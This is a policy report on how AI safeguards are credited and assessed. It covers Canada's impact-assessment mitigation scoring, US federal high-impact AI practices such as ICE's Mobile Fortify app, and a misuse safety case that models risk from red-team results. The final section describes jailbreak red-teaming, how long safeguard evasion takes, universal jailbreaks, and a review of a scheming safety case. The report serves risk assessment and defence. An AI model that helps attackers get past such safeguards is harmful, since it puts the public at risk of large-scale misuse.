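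Some controls may also count twice. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has departments rate the system's possible impact on people's health, finances and rights, then explain each rating, "including potential risks identified and mitigations in place". A team could rate an impact as moderate rather than high because an official checks the output, and then report that check among its mitigations. The raw score would then no longer estimate inherent risk, and the 15% deduction would apply to a score that the control had already lowered.

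A rule this crude can reasonably be defended, because officials in many departments have to apply it to very different systems, and few of them could justify an effectiveness figure for a consultation or an appeals process. The discount is also small. A perfect mitigation score removes 15%, whereas a single credit in layer of protection analysis removes 90% of a risk, and no system can fall by more than one level. Measures that the directive requires because of a system's level don't lower that level afterwards.

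The safeguards that the discount lets a department drop are thus a bigger problem than the discount's size. The department in the example earns its 15% mostly by reporting documentation, data checks and privacy measures, and it may then do without the official who makes the final decision. That official could be the control most likely to catch a wrong refusal. Departments also earn points for some measures that are compulsory. The Secretariat requires every department to monitor outcomes and offer any applicable recourse, yet the mitigation questions cover both.

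### Credit for intentions

Most of the controls do not exist at the design stage, so the Secretariat's 2025 text words many mitigation questions differently for the design and implementation phases. For example, a team in the design phase has to say whether it *will* have a documented process for testing its data for bias, while a team in the implementation phase has to say whether it *has* one. The scoring rule is the same in both phases, so a "yes" at the design stage earns credit for a planned control, with p in effect set to 1.

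One design question, "Will there be a recourse process planned or established", goes further, because a team could truthfully answer yes if it expected to have only a plan.

The early score is provisional, but the department uses it to determine which requirements it must meet during implementation. If the disability system scores 46.75%, the team can design it without a final human decision. If the bias testing is then late and the second assessment gives only 58 mitigation points, the system returns to level III shortly before launch. The department then has to add officials, training and a more senior approval to a process it designed to run without them. The people answering the questions therefore have a strong reason to find the four extra points that would avoid these changes.

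Missing information makes the early score even less reliable. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown control gets no credit, but lenient for risk questions, because an unknown danger adds as little as possible to the raw score. Although some questions offer "unsure" as an answer, a team that knows little about its future system may still get a lower raw score than one that has investigated it thoroughly.

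### What the second assessment, publication and peer review correct

The second assessment removes most of the credit for planned controls. A team that promised to log every time an official overrides the system must now say whether the log exists. The directive requires the final results before production, so a department can't rely on its design-stage answers when it launches. This resembles the release gate in the bank example, except that the department checks its own work.

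A few mitigation questions use the future tense in both phases, including whether the department will remove identifying details from personal information and whether it will regularly retrain the model or review its rules. The future tense makes sense for retraining, which can only happen later. But a department could have a control for removing identifying details in place by launch, and a yes answer doesn't show whether it does.

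For the other questions, answering yes to "have you" shows at most that a control is implemented. A department can truthfully report that it took steps against bias even if those steps made no difference. The Secretariat provides space to describe the metrics used, and elsewhere in the questionnaire it asks whether the department has compared the system's performance across groups of clients. Those answers could amount to evidence, but departments only have to be ready to supply documents "upon request", so they can complete the form without attaching test results.

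Publishing the answers lets outsiders challenge them. An advocacy group that knows of a failed appeals process can compare its experience with what the department reported. The group is less able to challenge an answer about an internal control, such as the accuracy of a data check, unless the department also publishes the results.

Peer reviewers can inspect the system, and the department must publish their review or a plain-language summary of it before the system goes into production. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department chooses the reviewers. In 2024, the Secretariat proposed stating in the directive that reviewers must examine the assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system. A reviewer who did so could ask to see the bias tests and reject a "yes" answer that lacked evidence.

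However, the score also decides whether a system needs a review. A system with a raw score of 28% would be in level II and need a reviewer. The deduction lowers its score to 23.8%, which is level I, so the department can launch it without anyone outside the department checking the answers that earned the deduction.

### Two published assessments

In the first example, an assessment reproduced on an immigration advice website, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC, 2023) reported a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35, which put the system in level II. Its current score was also 52, so it received no deduction. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. If IRCC used that version, it earned 76% of the mitigation points and fell two points short of the threshold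 for a deduction. Reaching the threshold would have reduced the score to 44.2, which is still within level II.

IRCC cites regular monitoring and quality assurance as mitigations, which it says help ensure that the tools work as intended and catch bias early. It describes the purpose of these controls but gives no error rate or number of problems found. IRCC adds that it may keep the system's rules from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system. This is plausible, since applicants could tailor their answers to known rules, but withholding the rules leaves outsiders more dependent on the department's own account and on the peer review.

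The second assessment covers a system for managing the Employment Insurance workload. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives it a raw score of 30 out of 126 (23.8%), a mitigation score of 29 and no deduction, and places it in level I. A raw score two or three points higher would have put it in level II, where it would have needed a peer review. Officers recalculate a case if the client inquires about it, but this check depends on clients noticing that something may be wrong. A separate branch reviews certain issues that clients have not declared.

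In both cases, the departments had reported a fair number of controls but received no credit because they scored below the 80% threshold. Two assessments are too few to establish how often departments receive the deduction or how often it changes the impact level.

In another case, IRCC published more than the form. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for a system that sorts applications from visitors includes a summary of the peer review by Shared Services Canada, which is outside the immigration department but still part of the federal government.

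### The 2025 revision and outside criticism

Canada amended the directive and the questionnaire on 24 June 2025, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into compliance, The Button Newsletter reported. The questionnaire now has 14 more risk questions and seven more mitigation questions than before. Consultations now account for 10 of the 77 mitigation points, up from 2 of 46. The 80% threshold and the 15% deduction have not changed.

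In 2024 the Secretariat also proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each assessment, and its 2026 guidance tells departments to review, approve and update the assessments they publish. A named official must now take responsibility for the answers, but that official also runs the program that would use the system.

The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, points out that the Canadian process relies on self-assessment, as do similar tools from Dubai and a university in Ghana. It does not measure how much this weakness distorts the scores. One way to measure it would be to have two teams score the same system separately and compare their answers.

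The Secretariat could also compare the two rounds of answers to measure p, the share of promised controls that departments deliver, though it would be relying on the departments' own accounts. Outsiders can't easily do this because the Secretariat asks departments to publish only the final version.

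## United States federal agencies: high-impact AI and unfinished safeguards

United States federal agencies must apply the same minimum practices to every "high-impact" AI system and stop using any system that falls short. Unlike Canadian departments, they get no credit for reporting controls. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued this policy in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21 and gave agencies a year to comply. During that year, some agencies ran high-impact systems with unfinished safeguards and said so in their public AI inventories.

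### The minimum practices

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum signed by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can meet this definition even if a person oversees the decision. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including biometric identification by law enforcement.

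Several of the minimum practices produce evidence about the system. Before deployment, the agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment, which a colleague who took no part in the development must review. After deployment, it must monitor the system for harm. Other practices are themselves controls. The agency must train the system's operators, provide human oversight and, where practicable, include a fail-safe that limits serious harm. It must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and let users and the public give feedback.

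The consequences of leaving a practice unfinished therefore depend on the practice. Nobody knows how often a system is wrong until its testing is finished, and a person whom the system has wrongly identified has no established way to correct the mistake until the appeal process is finished.

The memorandum sets no numerical pass mark for the tests. In the impact assessment, the agency must describe "any planned mitigation measures" for the harms it expects, and the official who accepts the risk must sign. That official could sign partly because of controls that do not exist yet, unless the assessment also states the risk without them.

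### The deadline and the ways around it

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the practices. After that, an agency had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply, even if it planned to finish the work later.

Agencies have three legitimate ways to keep using a system without completing every practice. One is for the agency's chief AI officer to waive a practice after assessing the risks of the specific system. The officer must conclude in writing that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. The agency gets no credit for the missing safeguard, because it openly states that it is going without it.

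The agency can also run the system as a pilot if the program is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency still has to apply the practices "where practicable".

An official can determine that a system presumed to be high-impact does not meet the definition, usually because its output is not a "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies had made this determination for 110 systems in the 2025 inventory, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the phrase "principal basis" could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision-making process.

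The memorandum is less clear about systems that agencies launched during the one-year grace period. It requires an impact assessment "before deploying any high-impact AI use case" but gives agencies the full year to document the practices. An agency that launched a system in May 2025 could argue that its assessment was not due until the following April, when it could no longer inform the decision to launch.

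### What agencies reported

Agencies describe their systems in annual public inventories. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), they had to publish the latest ones by 28 January 2026 and update them as needed to reflect the April deadline. Agencies report the status of each practice for every fully deployed high-impact system, mostly by multiple choice. OMB asks whether the agency has tested the system but not what the tests found, so a "yes" doesn't show how well the system works.

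AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's consolidated file, counts 445 high-impact systems among 3,611 in the 2025 edition. It sorts the agencies' varied answers into common categories:

| Practice | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
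| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

Of the 128 high-impact systems with an answer about the impact assessment, agencies had completed it for 37, or 29%. At least 91 high-impact systems therefore had an unfinished practice. The register does not show how many of them were deployed, but probably most were, because OMB required these answers only for deployed systems.

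For any given practice, about 71% of the systems have no answer. These blanks are harder to interpret because many of the systems may be pilots or still in development, and OMB does not require answers for those. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, looked only at deployed systems and found that more than 85% of high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk mitigation.

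These two counts can't both refer only to blank answers. If all 128 systems were deployed and had complete answers, the Brookings figure would require more than 850 deployed high-impact systems, but agencies reported only 445 at any stage. Brookings may have treated "in progress" as missing information, or agencies may have left other fields blank for some of the 128 systems, or some of those systems may not have been deployed.

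The label "in progress" can also mean that a test lacks only a final signature or that the agency has barely started it. All of these figures come from the agencies' own descriptions of their systems.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has the third-highest number of high-impact systems, reported better results under the previous administration's rules. In December 2024, DHS (2024) identified 29 deployed systems that could affect rights or safety and said that 24 complied with the minimum practices of the time. The rules and the list of systems have since changed, so the figures do not show that any particular safeguard got worse, but they suggest that DHS could complete such practices for most of these systems.

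### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people in the field. An officer photographs a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems compare it with government records and return possible matches, along with biographical details. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another part of DHS, also uses the app.

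ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify in the January 2026 inventory lists the app as deployed and high-impact, with an operational date of 20 May 2025, 47 days after OMB issued its memorandum. More than eight months after the app became operational, ICE still listed all eight practices as in progress. It was still testing the app, assessing its impact and developing monitoring protocols, and it had not finished setting up a fail-safe or an appeal process. ICE wrote that it would identify the app's potential impacts during the impact assessment.

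The entry's answer on operator training repeats its answer on monitoring protocols, apparently by mistake. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that DHS was still working to establish sufficient training for the app's operators.

ICE says it does not own the matching models and did not train, test or evaluate them, and it refers readers to CBP's separate entry. CBP may have tested the models, but testing the models alone would not cover every problem that can arise in the field, such as an officer taking a blurred photograph in poor light or treating a possible match as proof.

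Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* describes a report in which the advocacy groups Mijente, Just Futures Law and Surveillance Resistance Lab raise this second concern. According to the groups, ICE officials have treated a match as a definitive finding of citizenship status and could disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it. If officers do this, the app's error rate matters much more, because they no longer check its results independently.

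Officials said officers had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology to speed up arrests*. That would mean about 100 wrong matches if 1 use in 1,000 produced one, or about 1,000 if 1 in 100 did. The entry contains no error rate, so a reader can't tell whether either figure is close.

In a statement, DHS called the app "a lawful law-enforcement tool" that helps officers verify identity and immigration status accurately. Officials also said it had led to fewer detentions of people with legal status. In its own inventory entry, ICE listed the testing that could support this claim of effectiveness as unfinished. The claim could still be true, since an officer without the app may have to rely on less information. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026)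 reported that DHS did not respond to a request for comment on the inventory.

The agencies also relied on older documents for privacy. A coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025) cites an internal DHS analysis which found that the app required a privacy impact assessment. Privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that existing documentation was sufficient. One of these documents assesses a database that ICE uses, and it may not cover the risks of photographing people in the street and searching for matches on the spot.

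EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. An inventory entry can be complete even if none of the safeguards are finished, because the form accepts "in progress" as an answer, even when an agency gives it eight times.

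### How cybersecurity officials approve an unfinished system

Federal cybersecurity officials also approve systems with unfinished controls, but they record the gaps in more detail. OMB's Circular A-130 requires a senior official to authorise an information system before it operates. The official receives a security plan that marks each required control as implemented, partly implemented or planned, and a plan of action and milestones that lists each gap, who will close it and by what date. The official then decides whether the agency can accept the current risk and signs the decision.

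Suppose an agency wants to launch a benefits website, but staff can still log in with only a password. The security plan lists two-factor login as planned, and the plan of action gives the IT director three months to install it. Assessors estimate a 2% chance of a break-in each month until then, so the chance of at least one break-in over the three months is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. The official can accept that risk because people need the benefits, and can require staff to log in only from the office network in the meantime.

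The assessors base the 2% on the website as it is, without two-factor login, and the official takes responsibility for that figure. The official still gives the plan some credit by expecting the exposure to last only three months. An approval given before launch that takes effect only when the control works, like the bank's, would give the plan no credit.

The approval becomes misleading if the agency misses the promised date. If two-factor login takes 18 months to install, the chance of at least one break-in rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30%. The official accepted a 6% risk, but the agency took one about five times as large, even though the monthly estimate was right. By then, the website may also have become too important to switch off. The agency can prevent this by making the approval expire on the promised date, so that an official has to decide again. It should also keep the original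 date in the plan next to any new one, because a control that is a year late can look on schedule if staff overwrite the old date.

Even established security requirements can go unmet for long periods. FedScoop's *DHS watchdog flags lagging mobile device security, management* describes an audit by the DHS inspector general from December 2023 to March 2025. Staff in the DHS intelligence office had 650 apps on their mobile devices, and more than three-quarters posed a security risk, were explicitly banned or allowed prohibited activities. The audit covered missing and ignored controls, so it does not measure how often agencies miss their planned dates.

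DHS agreed with all 11 of the inspector general's recommendations. Some already count as resolved based on DHS's response, but a promise to fix a problem does not close a recommendation. These recommendations stay open until DHS submits a formal closeout letter and the inspector general reviews it.

Mobile Fortify had a security authorisation, according to ICE's entry. This does not make up for the unfinished AI practices, because Vought's memorandum treats the acceptance of AI risks as a separate process, and a system that is well protected against hackers can still match a face to the wrong person.

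The AI inventory also lacks the details that make the cybersecurity approach useful. OMB's fields do not include the date by which an agency will finish implementing a practice, the person responsible for it or any limits on use in the meantime. The official who accepts the AI risk has to sign the impact assessment, but ICE had not finished it. The entry showed that the safeguards were incomplete but not who had decided that officers could use the app without them.

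Conditional approval also works only if someone enforces the conditions. The advocacy groups' report cites documents showing that facial recognition tools received conditional approval despite questions about whether the testing was adequate. If officers can use a tool before its conditions are met, the agency has little reason to meet them quickly.

### After the April 2026 deadline

Around the deadline, several agencies changed their inventories. Some added information about their safeguards, while others removed the high-impact label, FedScoop reported. DHS did not publish its update until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard sections for its high-impact systems but had also reclassified or retired some of them:

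| System | Earlier status | Status in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Operational since September 2025, with safeguards in progress | Pilot, with the safeguard information deleted |
| AI-assisted resume screening (ICE) | In use since January 2026, with testing and assessment in progress | Retired |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | High-impact, with safeguard sections filled in | No longer high-impact, with the sections deleted and no reason given |
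| Consular Consolidated Database | High-impact | No longer high-impact, because DHS says it only helps officers search visa data |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Not yet deployed | Deployed since June 2025, with risks and mitigations described |

Retiring a system removes its risk, and OMB's memorandum required agencies to discontinue systems that did not comply. Reclassifying a system as a pilot, however, may change only which rules apply to it. ICE's licence-plate tool had been operational since September 2025, and the agency did not explain why it now counted as a pilot. The new label could be accurate if ICE also cut back the tool's use. If the tool continued to operate as before, the change removed the obligation to finish the safeguards without reducing the risk.

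ICE had been using the translation tool for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. ICE had listed it as still in development, so any count of deployed systems with unfinished safeguards would have missed it.

FedScoop's account does not mention Mobile Fortify, so it does not show whether ICE had completed the app's eight practices by July. The update also does not explain how DHS handled non-compliant systems between April and July. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, raised this question with FedScoop about systems that previously had no safeguard information. The department may have finished the work on time and published it late, or it may have kept using systems when it should have stopped. DHS did not respond to a request for comment.

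A revised DHS directive on AI took effect in September 2026. It now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions on certain uses. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* notes that a waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, so the officer cannot use it to avoid OMB's minimum practices. The officer must also document the reasons for an exception. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* reported an objection from Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, that these waivers have no expiry date and need no independent review or public notice. OMB's own waivers, by contrast, require annual recertification and a public summary.

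In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO's February finding concerned the required information in the January inventory. That inventory gave little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. To judge a tool like Mobile Fortify, an outsider would need its error rate in the field, the number of people officers wrongly detained after a match, and the date each safeguard began operating.

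## A safety case for safeguards against misuse: computing residual risk from test results

An inventory entry can show that a safeguard exists, but a release decision depends on how much harm the safeguard prevents. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) explain how an AI developer could calculate this from red-teaming results. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute. The developer in their example is hypothetical, so the paper contains no test results for a real product.

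### The harm, the attackers and the safeguards

The developer in the example has an AI assistant that could meaningfully help somebody cause large-scale harm without safeguards in place. The developer therefore can't argue that the assistant is too weak to be dangerous and has to show that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Experts narrow a broad danger, such as cyberattacks, to a specific route, such as writing a virus. The developer then sets a threshold, T, for the expected harm it will accept, measured for example in deaths or financial losses per year.

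The attackers are novices, meaning individuals with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. A person counts as making an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. The safety case depends on the claim that helping such people along this one route is the only way the assistant could push the risk above the threshold. The evidence for this is the judgement of experts who have seen the results of capability tests. If they are wrong and the assistant also helps a skilled, well-funded group, the calculation omits the risk from that group.

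The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers on both inputs and outputs. It checks users' identities, bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It pays people who report jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) and updates its models every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

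### Measuring the effort

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the help an attacker would need at each stage. The team that builds the safeguards does not see these requests, so it cannot tune the safeguards to them. A red team then tries to get the requests answered. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer. Each tester's results form a curve that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

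The curves are only useful if the testers are at least as capable and determined as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, pay them bonuses for success and drop those who do much worse than the rest. Nobody on the team would be allowed to own shares in the company. The testers would get a cash budget and at least as much information as a novice would have. They could also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs answers in a particular order.

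Account bans complicate the test because a banned tester stops producing data. The developer therefore leaves accounts open in the main test, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust that figure for illegal methods that the testers can't try.

### From effort to annual risk

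The paper's "uplift model" converts these times into a risk estimate. Uplift is the extra risk that the assistant creates compared with a world without it. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this link between test results and real-world risk as the paper's key contribution. The model calculates the annual risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from each success. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t, so the integral is the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant, for the unprotected assistant and for the assistant with safeguards. Only p(t) changes. (The paper's printed equation for the world without the assistant uses the unprotected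 assistant's curve, apparently by mistake, since the definitions include a separate curve for that case.)

The red team's results determine how far the safeguards shift p(t). An attacker using the unprotected assistant makes Q requests a day and so finishes r requests after r/Q days. With safeguards, the same attacker needs an additional E(r) days to evade them, but has the same chance of success on finishing:

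p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The safeguards therefore earn credit for delaying attackers, even if a persistent attacker could eventually get every request answered. The delay reduces risk because each attacker gets less done before giving up.

The equations can produce a negative uplift if the safeguards make working with the assistant slower than working alone. A sensible attacker would then stop using the assistant, so an assessor should treat the uplift as zero.

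### A worked calculation

The following inputs are invented for illustration:

| Input | Value | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per year | 20 | Expert estimate |
| Damage per success | $500 million | Expert estimate |
| Average time an attacker invests | 100 days | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success in 100 days without the assistant | 0.1% | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success in 100 days with the unprotected assistant | 2% | Expert estimate based on capability tests |
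| Requests per day to the unprotected assistant | 1 | Expert estimate based on capability tests |
| Time to evade the safeguards, per request | 4 days | Red team |
| Maximum acceptable uplift | $40 million a year | Developer's decision |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the chance of success grows in proportion to the time invested, so that only the average time matters. Without the assistant, the annual risk is 20 × $500 million × 0.001 = $10 million. With the unprotected assistant, it is 20 × $500 million × 0.02 = $200 million.

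With safeguards, each request takes five days instead of one. An attacker therefore gets as much done in 100 days as they would in 20 with the unprotected assistant, and the chance of success falls to 0.4%. The annual risk is $40 million. Subtracting the $10 million that would exist without the assistant gives an uplift of $30 million, so the developer can release the assistant. The mitigation credit is $160 million, or 80% of the risk from the unprotected assistant.

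Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were:

| Change | Uplift per year | Within the $40 million limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $30 million | Yes |
| Attackers need 2 days per request instead of 4 | $57 million | No |
| Half of attackers need 1 day and half need 7 | $52.5 million | No |
| Attackers make 40 attempts a year instead of 20 | $60 million | No |
| The safeguards fail completely for one month a year | $43 million | No |
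| The safeguards fail completely for three months a year | $70 million | No |

If attackers are more skilled than the red team and evade the safeguards twice as fast, the uplift almost doubles. The assistant stays within the limit only if attackers need at least three days per request, so the red team's measurement of four days leaves a margin of one day.

In the row with two groups of attackers, the average is still four days per request, but the uplift is 75% higher because the faster group gains much more than the slower group loses. A developer who reports only the red team's average can therefore understate the risk. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by collecting a separate curve for each tester and treating evasion time as a distribution.

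The last two rows show the effect of response time. They assume that attackers benefit fully as soon as the safeguards fail, which is pessimistic because an attempt takes months. Clymer and colleagues simulated a more gradual rise in risk after a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who responded within one month would have been in time. That result assumes the jailbreak does not prompt more people to attempt an attack, which seems optimistic if news of it spreads widely.

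### Measured inputs, guesses and promises

Only the evasion time comes directly from tests of the safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the time attackers will invest. Doubling any of these estimates doubles the uplift in the example, and more red-teaming would not reveal an error in them.

The unprotected assistant's effect on an attacker's chance of success is partly measured, for example through human uplift trials, in which researchers compare how people with and without access to a model perform on a task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they do, and that people often rely on such trials without knowing where the findings stop applying.

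In the safety case, the developer claims that it will correct a dangerous deployment within one month, and cites only its own policy as evidence. The response is therefore a planned control, and the case relies on it to keep the risk below the threshold after release. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and suggest that developers practise their response before deployment. A developer that fixed a planted weakness in ten days during such a drill would have evidence for the claim. It could also test how quickly it can restrict access to the assistant, which is the paper's last resort if a repair fails.

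### What counts as evidence

The safety case builds on the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which recommend five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, documents evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim. The institute accepts as evidence red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attempts to find weaknesses, and wants third parties to gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Its paper *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

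The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on mitigations mainly describes what its members do or are exploring. Its examples of evidence include a classifier's recall (the share of harmful content it flags) and precision (the share of flagged content that is harmful), exercises in which one team attacks while another defends, and post-release records of how often interventions succeed. For models of residual risk, the report suggests a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to find those that matter most, much as the table above does. Neither the institute's five steps nor the Forum's report sets a pass mark. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations*, also from 2025, does not name an ideal combination of safeguards because researchers were still working out how to measure their resistance to new attacks.

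Testing each part separately can miss a shared weakness, like the login service that all three of the bank's controls relied on. In the hypothetical system, the developer bans accounts after detecting suspicious requests, and it uses its output classifier to find many of the jailbreaks it patches. Separate tests might show that a ban delays an attacker by a week and that a patch works within a day, but neither helps much against an attacker the classifiers never detect. The main test partly addresses this by recording when each tester would have been banned, so the ban penalty applies only to testers the system detects.

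Testing only the whole system creates another problem, because the result doesn't show which safeguard produced it. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) measured how much more often systems that answer biology questions intervened on risky questions than on matched harmless ones. Two of the six configurations passed, and both added a safeguard to the same underlying model, Claude Opus. The model provider's own refusals accounted for a difference of 55.3 percentage points. The added safeguard lowered that difference by 4.3 points in one configuration and didn't change it in the other. An assessor who looked only at the final answers would have credited both added safeguards, though neither increased the difference.

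Mahato tested both configurations on 104 new pairs of questions. Both configurations still intervened more often on the risky questions, but they also interfered with too many harmless ones. The upper confidence bounds for harmless questions were about 52% and 41%, above the study's limit of 20%. Mahato claims no reduction in biological risk, because the study did not measure it.

The same model can also have different safeguards on different platforms. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends judging safeguards separately for each major deployment. It also finds that current evaluations concentrate on the model and do not cover all the other layers, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

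### Objections and replies

Paying red teams well doesn't remove every difference between them and real attackers. A few dozen testers might miss a weakness that one of a million users finds, and they may have to work with harmless substitutes if the real requests are too dangerous to share. Clymer and colleagues reply that the developer should choose a team more skilled than the average novice and make its task easier than the attacker's. They also want the red team to keep working after release, with months to search for jailbreaks and permission to find them online or buy them, as attackers would.

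Continued testing helps only if weaknesses are discovered. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a strategic attacker may save a jailbreak for a more capable future model. The attacks seen so far would then make safeguards look stronger than they are. This matters less for novices who rely on published jailbreaks than for organised groups, which the safety case excludes.

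A figure such as $30 million also looks more precise than its inputs justify. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. They still consider an uncertain model generally more useful than none, and they recommend inputs that err towards overstating the risk. But these overstatements multiply. If experts in the example doubled their estimates of the attempts, the damage and the time invested, the uplift would rise eightfold to $240 million, more than the original estimate for the assistant with no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that overly cautious evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

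Reporting a range would be more honest than choosing one cautious figure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines estimates from experts and language models in a Bayesian network (a set of linked probabilities) and samples from it. The samples can show how uncertain the total is and which inputs contribute most to that uncertainty.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes limiting the conclusion of a safety case as well as its inputs. Assessors would calculate the maximum confidence that each piece of evidence can support, and a safety case that claimed more than its evidence allows would be unsound. The paper does not work out how to combine limits for different kinds of evidence, and it doubts that the idea would work in real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments. It still holds that safety tests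 have some value.

Reviewers can challenge the argument without recalculating anything. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments for why the original case might not justify deployment. That case concerned a model's ability to scheme, but the technique would also suit a misuse case. A reviewer could, for example, set out reasons to doubt that the red team is more capable than the attackers.

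Safeguards also change after testing. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers might change as it learns from real use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain linear probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, for each new version of the model. After such changes, the red team's figure of four days per request would describe the old system. Clymer and colleagues propose testing continuously and acting before the estimated risk crosses the threshold.

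That answer fails if an attacker can cause harm faster than the developer can respond. Clymer and colleagues accept that their method is hard to apply to harms that need only a few requests or a few days, and leave these as an open problem. An unprepared response may also be slow. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, government officials improvised when people feared that attackers could get around the safeguards on Fable, a model Anthropic had already released to the public.

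### Retesting before release

Developers can use part of the method without estimating annual risk. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), evaluators tested a model before release against fixed limits on how much it could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The results met or approached some of the limits, most notably for radiological weapons. The developer trained the model to address the problems found, updated its content moderation and ran the tests again, and the model no longer exceeded the limits. The developer gave the new safeguards credit only after putting them in place and retesting the model.

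However, the developer had aimed the new training at the weaknesses found in the first tests. If the second round used similar tasks, the model may have passed by learning to handle those tasks rather than the wider danger. Clymer and colleagues' rule of keeping the test requests from the people who build the safeguards would reduce this problem. The evaluators also judged attack plans that nobody carried out, so the tests can't show how often such a plan would succeed, a figure that an annual risk estimate needs.

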